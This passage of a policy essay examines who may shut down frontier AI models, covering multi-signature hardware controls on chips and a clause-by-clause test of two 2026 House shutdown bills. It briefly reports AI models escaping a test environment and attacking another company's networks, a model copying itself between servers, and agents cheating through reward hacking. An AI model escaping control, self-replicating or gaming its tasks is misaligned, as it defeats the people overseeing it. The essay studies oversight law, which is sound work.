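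Private lawsuits are another backup. Before *Slaughter* was decided, *Congress Must Stand Up to the Supreme Court's Attacks on Independent Agencies* (2025) proposed allowing them under laws that only an agency can now enforce. The proposal follows employment discrimination law, under which a worker first takes a complaint to a federal agency and can then go to court. Because plaintiffs need standing, such suits work better against a faulty hiring program than against a model that might one day cause a catastrophe.

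### Chips that need several signatures

A hostile official can ignore a consent requirement that exists only on paper. Some researchers propose building the requirement into the chips that train and run frontier models, under names such as "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". A secure processor beside the main chip would hold rules, such as a maximum size for a training run, and block any job that broke them. The rules would be software, and the processor would accept new ones only with valid digital signatures from enough keyholders, say two of three.

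If the keyholders were the United States, China and an international agency, neither government could loosen the limit on its own chips without a second signature, and a new president couldn't change this by memo. This is an advantage over statutes, treaties and commissions, which somebody has to enforce against the official in charge.

The weakness is that the government being restrained has the chips in its own buildings. It can spend years trying to open the secure processor, or use older chips that don't have one. It could also steal or extort a key. Engineers can make tampering difficult and easy to detect, but detection helps only if inspectors can visit and other governments respond.

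If all three parties had to sign every update, then under the assumptions of the earlier keyholder calculation, a proper update, such as a security fix, would have a 0.488 chance of failing to get all three signatures. A two-of-three rule lowers that risk, but any two parties could then write rules that disabled the third's chips. Designers could reduce this danger by fixing some limits permanently in hardware, such as preventing any update from reporting what a chip's owner is computing, but they could not then correct a mistake in those limits.

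Designers must also decide what the chips do if the keyholders can't agree. If the old rules continue, a deadlock leaves an outdated limit in place. If the chips need a new licence every month and stop without one, a deadlock shuts down the hospitals and banks that depend on them, and a keyholder can demand concessions in return for signing. For chips in ordinary commercial use, letting the old rules continue seems much safer.

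### The case for a single decision-maker

The best argument against dividing authority is that it slows action. Suppose three keyholders are all willing to consent to a request. Each takes six hours on average to answer, their delays are independent, and an answer is equally likely at any moment, however long the wait has already been. The first consent then arrives after two hours on average, the second after five and the third after eleven. Requiring all three consents instead of one therefore adds nine hours on average, and a model that is copying itself between servers could do a great deal in that time. In June 2026, by contrast, one department had two models offline within a day of making its demands.

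Dividing authority can also weaken accountability. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 70* that having several executives "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", and the Supreme Court quoted him in *Slaughter*. The majority added that when officials use power badly, people should know whom to blame and whom to fire. The EU's delayed AI rules support this point, since several bodies shared the blame and none faced consequences. The majority also doubted that independent agencies are independent at all, suggesting that officials who escape the president's control often do what members of Congress want.

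Clear responsibility restrains an official only if people can judge what the official did. The public knew that Howard Lutnick had signed the letter of 12 June, but he didn't publish the evidence for it, so voters couldn't judge whether he deserved blame. Elections are also poorly suited to correcting one bad AI order, because voters have hundreds of other issues to weigh, and a second-term president can't run again.

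One argument for a single national standard is the cost of complying with state laws, which falls hardest on small companies that can't employ lawyers for fifty states. Another is that state laws can conflict. One state might order a company to publish a flaw immediately, while another ordered it to keep the flaw secret until it had a fix. Congress could resolve such conflicts by letting the federal rule prevail wherever a company can't obey both, without displacing state laws that only require more. Companies would still face fifty sets of paperwork, which is a real drawback of keeping state laws as a second line of defense.

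Requiring more consents for longer orders answers much of the argument about speed. The director can order a suspension alone, but it ends on day ten unless a judge confirms it. A judge is also the most practical choice for the second consent in the United States, because *Slaughter* lets the president fire almost any official with executive power and *Chadha* keeps Congress from voting on individual orders except by passing a law. Under the earlier assumptions, requiring both the director and a judge gives a 0.04 risk of an improper long suspension and a 0.36 risk of blocking a proper one. The second risk is high, but by then the government has had ten days to gather evidence and the company ten days to fix the fault.

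## Two AI shutdown bills tested clause by clause

On 23 July 2026, US House members introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary shut down an AI model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would give this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would give it to the Secretary of Commerce. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment. The models attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

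Lieu's office posted a text dated 13 July, and Trahan's posted one dated 22 July. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said he wanted to add explicit rules on containing models and hoped a committee would take up the bill in September. That month, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Neither shutdown bill appears to have changed by early December, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless they pass.

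### How to test a clause

The test works on any oversight law. A reader takes one clause at a time and asks:

1. What would a faithful implementer do with it?
2. What would a careless one do, or forget to do?
3. How would a hostile one misuse it, or avoid using it?
4. What is the worst result that a competent government lawyer could defend in court?
5. Who could stop that result, and how soon?
6. What wording would prevent it, and what would that wording cost a faithful implementer?

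The reader then checks clauses in pairs, since two harmless clauses can do damage together, and runs the test again on each repair.

The Kill Switch Act gives a company 48 hours after a shutdown order to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The request doesn't suspend the order, and it counts as refused if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. A careless Secretary might let the five days pass while a harmless model stayed offline, and a hostile one might stay silent on purpose to avoid giving reasons. The company could go to the D.C. Circuit, but that court has no deadline for ruling.

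Repairing the clause by making silence cancel the order would let a careless Secretary release an escaped model by forgetting to answer. Treating silence as refusal also helps the company, because a court would probably decline to hear its case while its request was pending. Without the five-day limit, a Secretary could then keep the company out of court by never answering. A better repair would keep the limit, require written reasons with the original order, and end the order on day ten unless a judge confirmed it, with an exception for confirmed escapes.

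### The AI Kill Switch Act

As introduced, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives 2026) covers AI systems whose computation would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the technical ability to stop their systems. If the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, the Secretary may order "proportionate" action, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their consent.

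| Clause | Faithful | Careless | Hostile: worst lawful result | Who could stop it, and when | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly redefinition of who is covered | Keeps up with cheaper training | Misses the deadline, so the definitions go stale | Covers nobody, or reaches a small company that criticised the government | A court reviewing the rule, in months or years | Cap each change and apply one threshold to all |
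| "Loss-of-control scenario" | Acts on escapes | Shuts down a model over a minor fault | Picks one disfavoured company out of many with similar faults | D.C. Circuit, with no deadline | Require serious harm or a substantial risk of it |
| No expiry on orders | Lifts the order once the company fixes the fault | Forgets to lift it | Keeps a model offline indefinitely | D.C. Circuit, if the company sues within 60 days | End orders after 30 days without a new finding |
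| Fines up to $20 million a day | Matches the fine to the violation | Sets the same fine for everyone | Ruins a small company that contests an order | A court, if it suspends the order | Link the maximum to daily revenue |
| Report to Congress after an order | Reports within days | Reports months later | Delays until the order no longer matters | Congress can ask, but the bill sets no date | Set a three-day deadline |

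The $500 million threshold would limit the bill to major developers and system builders when it took effect, as a lawyer quoted by TechTarget expects, but the Secretary must revise the definitions within 90 days and every year after that. The only fixed limit is an exemption for personal, academic and non-commercial use. The Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, but may also consider any other factor they think relevant. Because Congress would expressly give the Secretary the job of defining these terms, *Loper Bright* would probably protect companies less than usual.

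The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is too broad in one way and too narrow in another. It includes a system that pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator", whether or not anyone is harmed. An agent that cheats on a coding task, as many models did in the reward-hacking experiments, arguably fits this definition. If most large companies have such incidents, the Secretary can choose whom to punish.

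One of the bill's examples of loss of control is a system that disobeys its developer or operator in a "high-stakes context". Suppose the Pentagon is the operator and Claude refuses an instruction because Anthropic built it to refuse. Anthropic would reply that it intended the refusal, but because the bill says "developer or operator", a hostile Secretary could argue that disobeying the operator is enough. The bill should state that a refusal the developer designed is not a loss of control.

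The definition is too narrow because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models escaped during routine testing. A faithful Secretary could say that the test ended when the models reached Hugging Face, since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. A Secretary who wanted to protect OpenAI could call the whole episode structured testing, a term the bill doesn't define. Adding the sentence "Testing ends when a system affects anything outside the test environment" would fix this.

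The bill lets the Secretary order a company to cut off particular users. The Secretary can name an account as posing a risk of an incident, or even of a breach of the law or the company's terms of service. After one genuine incident, a hostile Secretary could order a company to suspend a newspaper's account. A judge would probably find this disproportionate, but the bill gives only the company a right to seek review, and the company might prefer to stay on good terms with the Secretary.

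Orders have no end date, but a company has only 48 hours to request reconsideration and 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit for review. If it needs 90 days to repair its model, both deadlines will have passed before it can make its best argument, which is that the model has been repaired. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to lift an order once the danger is over. The company could still ask for relief and try to sue over a refusal under general administrative law, but the bill doesn't mention that route.

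The fines are harsh for the smallest companies covered and possibly too low for the largest. A company just above the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI systems, so the maximum fine of $20 million a day is roughly 15 times its daily revenue. If it disobeyed an order during a 200-day lawsuit and lost, it could owe $4 billion. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a system earns over $20 million a day, so paying the fine could cost it less than shutting the system down. The Secretary could then refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to compel the shutdown.

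The bill also excuses violations caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is sensible when a report fails to upload, but a company whose kill switch fails after a shutdown order can also blame a defect and take a month to repair it without breaking the law. The clause should exclude shutdown orders.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives 2026) is much longer and restrains the Secretary more. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours. "Very large" developers, which have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years, must also hire a licensed private verifier.

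The Secretary of Commerce can restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding.

| Clause | Faithful | Careless | Hostile: worst lawful result | Who could stop it, and when | Repair |
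|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written finding | Explains the evidence | Uses boilerplate | Avoids a technical assessment by never publishing test methods | A Washington trial court, once the order is final | Require published methods before a final order |
| 45-day provisional order | Stops an urgent danger | Lets an order on a dangerous model lapse | Shuts down a critic's model while courts can't review the order | The department's own hearing officer, within 30 days of a request | Allow court review from the first day |
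| 90-day final order | Renews only if the danger remains | Renews on old evidence | Renews indefinitely | The same court, with no deadline for ruling | Require a judge's or Congress's approval after 150 days |
| Exclusive means | Uses this procedure | Reaches for a familiar export power | Gives a different reason and uses another law | The same court, if the company sues | Cover any restriction based on what a model can do |
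| Verifier's 72-hour referral | Decides quickly | Leaves it unread | Ignores every referral | Nobody can compel an order | Require a decision, with reasons, within 72 hours |
| Thresholds that can only rise | Frees harmless models | Never reviews them | Raises them until they cover no one | A court reviewing the rule, or Congress | Allow reductions and cap increases |
| Under Secretary chosen by the Secretary | Hires experts | Leaves the post empty | Appoints someone who will do nothing | Congress, by changing the law | Set a deadline, a budget and Senate confirmation |
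| Preemption | Gives companies one standard | Blocks state rules before federal ones work | Uses the federal law to prevent any oversight | Congress, over a likely veto | Make preemption depend on working federal rules |

Under the bill, a catastrophic risk can be "imminent" even if the harm is years away. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A hostile Secretary could therefore say that a model which might help hackers do over $1 billion of damage in three years presents the risk today. The bill should require a substantial likelihood of harm within a stated period. It does limit which dangers count. The list covers help with weapons, cyberattacks and certain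 crimes without human oversight, and escape from human control, so political misinformation doesn't qualify.

### The first 45 days of a FRONTIER order

A company that receives a provisional order has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The order lapses seven days after that decision unless the Secretary issues a final one. The order therefore ends or becomes final within 37 days of the company's request.

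During this time, a court can review the order only if a company claims that the emergency section itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. This exception doesn't cover a claim like the one that succeeded before Judge Lin in California, where Anthropic argued that officials had used their powers to punish its speech. A judge might hear such a claim anyway, since judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims. The drafters should settle the point by letting courts hear any claim that a particular order is unconstitutional.

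Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order at the hearing. But the bill requires only "adequate evidence", and the Secretary chooses the hearing officer. The Secretary doesn't bear that burden in court, where a judge can suspend a final order only after determining that it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Under the ordinary test for a stay, a company that met the other factors would need to show only that it was likely to win.

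A careless Secretary can lose the power to suspend a dangerous model by missing a deadline. Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order, the company asks for a hearing, and the Secretary still hasn't decided by day 45. The provisional order lapses, and the Secretary can't replace it with a final order because the hearing is unresolved. A second provisional order requires materially different facts, and the exclusive-means clause rules out other powers. The government then can't suspend the model for catastrophic risk on the evidence it has. A Secretary who wanted to protect the company could let the order lapse on purpose, and the next Secretary would also be unable to act on that evidence. Dropping the ban on repeat orders would let a Secretary hostile to the company reissue them indefinitely, so it would be better to allow one repeat with a judge's permission.

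### A way around the exclusive-means clause

The exclusive-means clause is the best provision in either bill for preventing a repeat of June 2026. It binds the president as well as the agencies, makes any order that violates it unenforceable, and lets the company sue. A court can't treat another statute as an exception unless that statute expressly refers to the clause.

But the clause applies only when officials act wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official can still use export controls by citing a smaller danger or a different reason, such as the foreign military-intelligence users in Lutnick's letter. The company would have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. The Pentagon could still label a supplier a supply-chain risk, because its stated reason would be the supplier's reliability. Drafters could close most of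 this gap by covering any restriction based on a model's abilities and naming the few other laws that officials may still use.

The bill's registration clause could give officials another way to stop a company from operating its models. Starting one year after enactment, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years may not operate a frontier model unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The Under Secretary prescribes the form. A careless official might never issue it, and a hostile one could keep rejecting a particular company's statement as incomplete. The fine is only $10,000 a day, but the Attorney General can also ask for an injunction. A judge would probably refuse to shut down a company over the office's own failure, but the bill could remove the doubt by treating a statement as filed when the company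 sends it.

### How neglect could leave nobody in charge

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. That period begins when the verifier reaches its conclusion, not when it first sees evidence. Only the very large developers have verifiers. The developer chooses and pays its verifier, which may make the verifier slow to reach a conclusion the developer doesn't want. A licensed verifier can lose its licence, but it is immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the lawsuit concerns a death or serious injury and the plaintiff can prove wilful misconduct.

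The bill requires the Secretary only to receive the referral. The Secretary "may" then issue an order, so under *Heckler* a court would almost certainly refuse to review a decision to do nothing. State attorneys general can opt in to receive referrals, which would at least give someone else a record of the neglect. But they opt in under federal regulations, and the Under Secretary "may" write the procedures but isn't required to.

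*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that only one line, in the definitions, establishes the office of Under Secretary. Unlike the other under secretaries of commerce, this one doesn't need Senate confirmation. A June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts, and placed the work in CAISI. The introduced bill provides no funding or hiring powers and doesn't mention CAISI. The essay predicts "an unprepared, underpowered office".

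If the Secretary never fills the post, the verification scheme never starts, because developers don't have to hire a verifier until a year after the first verifier receives a licence. A court could enforce the 180-day deadline for writing the licensing regulations, but licensing a particular applicant requires judgement that a court can't supply. The ban on state laws that require audits still takes effect immediately.

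The thresholds have the same problem. The Under Secretary can raise them but can't lower them, so a more efficient training method could put dangerous models permanently outside the law. A hostile Under Secretary could also raise the computation threshold from 10^26 to 10^28. It is unclear whether a successor could undo this, since repealing an increase would lower the threshold. The bill directs the Under Secretary to choose levels that cover the dangerous models, which would give a judge a reason to reject an extreme figure. But the ban on state incident-reporting laws covers any AI model, so raising the threshold would end federal reporting for some models without letting states replace it.

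The clause on thresholds also cites subsections of the definitions by letter, but the list is numbered. This is one of several broken cross-references in the bill. The letters match the numbers in order ("l", the twelfth letter, corresponds to item 12), so a judge would probably correct the mistake, but a company might use it to delay a case first.

### Preemption that outlives the federal duties

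According to the sponsors' summary, the preemption clause targets laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States keep their general laws, their protections for children and their rules for businesses that use AI. The June draft would have limited preemption to three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The introduced bill has no end date, so Congress would have to pass a new law to restore the states' powers.

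The bill also lacks a severability clause, which states what happens to the rest of a law if a court strikes down part of it. Judges normally keep the remaining parts with or without such a clause, so preemption would probably survive even if a court struck down the federal reporting duties. The usual severability clause would only make this more certain. States instead need a clause that ends preemption on a subject whenever the matching federal duty is not in force. This clause would help if the court's objection applied only to the federal scheme, or if nobody had licensed a verifier. It wouldn't help if a court had found that all compulsory safety reports violate free speech, because state reporting laws would then fail too.

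### June 2026 under each bill

Lieu argues that the export controls on Anthropic's models prove the need for the Kill Switch Act, because "Washington had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument". The argument for having a procedure is sound, but the bill probably wouldn't have applied in June. It applies only after an incident has occurred, and officials were reacting to a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found, probably in what the bill would count as testing. The bill also has no exclusive-means clause, so officials who wanted the models offline could still have sent the same export letter.

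Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could have issued a provisional order that evening. He would have had to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, explain in writing any decision not to give notice, and send Congress a copy within three days. He would also have had to lift the order once the conditions were met or the risk had passed, which would have made it harder to hold out for unrelated commitments. But the actual controls lasted 18 days, and an order of that length would have ended before a court could review an ordinary claim that it was unlawful. Congress would have seen the order, but the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

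The two sides would also have disagreed about the definition of catastrophic risk. The bill counts only help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available", which supports Anthropic's argument that other public models could find the same flaws. But another part of the definition excludes public information only if it comes from a source other than a large AI model, which favours the government. Congress should decide whether a company is excused for releasing a dangerous ability that another company has already released.

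### What companies and the Center for American Progress proposed

Neither bill meets all four of the Center for American Progress's demands for a power to restrict models.

| Demand | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | Orders have no end date | 45 days, then 90, with unlimited renewals |
| Disclosure | Report to Congress, with no deadline | Congress sees every order within three days, but the public doesn't see provisional ones |
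| Judicial review | Available from the first day | Mostly unavailable until the order is final |
| Congressional override | None | None |

Combining the Kill Switch Act's immediate review with the FRONTIER Act's expiry dates would be better than either alone. Because of *Chadha*, the most practical way for Congress to override long orders is to have them end unless it votes to extend them.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer than the Kill Switch Act to the blocking power that Anthropic called for in June. It also goes further by letting the Secretary restrict a model that a company uses only internally. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, set out a broader plan that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. The plan would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days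 before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

Unlike anything in the two bills, the waiting period doesn't depend on an official finding a danger. A faithful regulator would use the time to test the model, but if a careless one did nothing, the company would lose two or three months and nobody would be safer. A company could also avoid the wait by making several improvements too small to count as "much stronger". To prevent both problems, the rule would need to measure total improvement since the last wait and require the regulator to publish a test result before the wait ended. It would then need a second deadline, or a hostile regulator could stop a company indefinitely by never publishing.

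The same questions apply to managers under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy. The April 2025 version let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, but it would do the checking itself.

The FRONTIER Act would make it an offence, with fines of up to $1 million a day, for a large developer to break its published framework. But the developer could still rewrite the framework, within federal minimum requirements, and wait 30 days before publishing its reasons. A manager could weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later. Requiring the explanation 30 days before any change, except one that strengthens safeguards, would place little burden on a careful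 company.

### Critics and supporters

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that regulated companies shape the rules to benefit themselves. The charge fits the bills only in part. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, so it is hard to see as a plan to protect them from start-ups. But preemption without an end date, thresholds that can only rise and a Secretary who never has to act would all suit a large company with allies in government. On this evidence, capture is more likely to lead to neglect than to excessive regulation.

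Roll Call reported that another critic, a safety group, said the June draft did not do enough about the "dangers of advanced AI". Supporters include Fathom, which promotes independent verification and called the FRONTIER Act the most complete federal framework yet for such verification. In a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers and deploy in riskier markets. That is plausible for the technical ability to stop a model, but it doesn't settle who may order a shutdown.

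### Limits of the test and ways to improve it

The test shows what a hostile implementer could do but doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to do it. Fixing every weakness without weighing those probabilities would produce the sort of cumbersome agency that Moe described. The test also considers only lawful conduct, so a clause can pass and still fail against an official who ignores court orders. What counts as lawful is partly a guess, because no court has interpreted either bill, and two courts read the supply-chain statutes in opposite ways in Anthropic's cases.

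One person reading a bill will also miss things. Congress could give the text to two teams, one playing a Secretary who wants to destroy a particular company and the other playing the company, its lawyers and a judge. In 2024 the Brennan Center helped run similar exercises, where participants acted out a president's attempts to misuse existing powers. Such games are good for finding unexpected moves, but their outcomes depend heavily on who is playing.

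AI can make searching for loopholes less work. *Detecting tax evasion*, a 2016 study by Hemberg and colleagues, simulated tax schemes and audit rules that evolved against each other. Liu and colleagues' model found loopholes while playing the regulated party, but having a model play the official doesn't require training a new one. A committee's staff could give an existing model the text of a bill and an official's hostile aim, then ask for lawful ways to achieve it. They could have lawyers check the answers, since a model may invent a power that doesn't exist. The staff should do this before the bill passes, because a hostile official could run the same search.

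The test also needs to be validated. Researchers could give the original text of old statutes, such as the National Emergencies Act, to readers who don't know what happened next, and count how many of the later failures they predict. The sample would also need to include statutes that worked well, because a reader who predicts that every law will fail will be right about all the ones that did. An AI model would be a poor subject, since its training data probably includes what happened.
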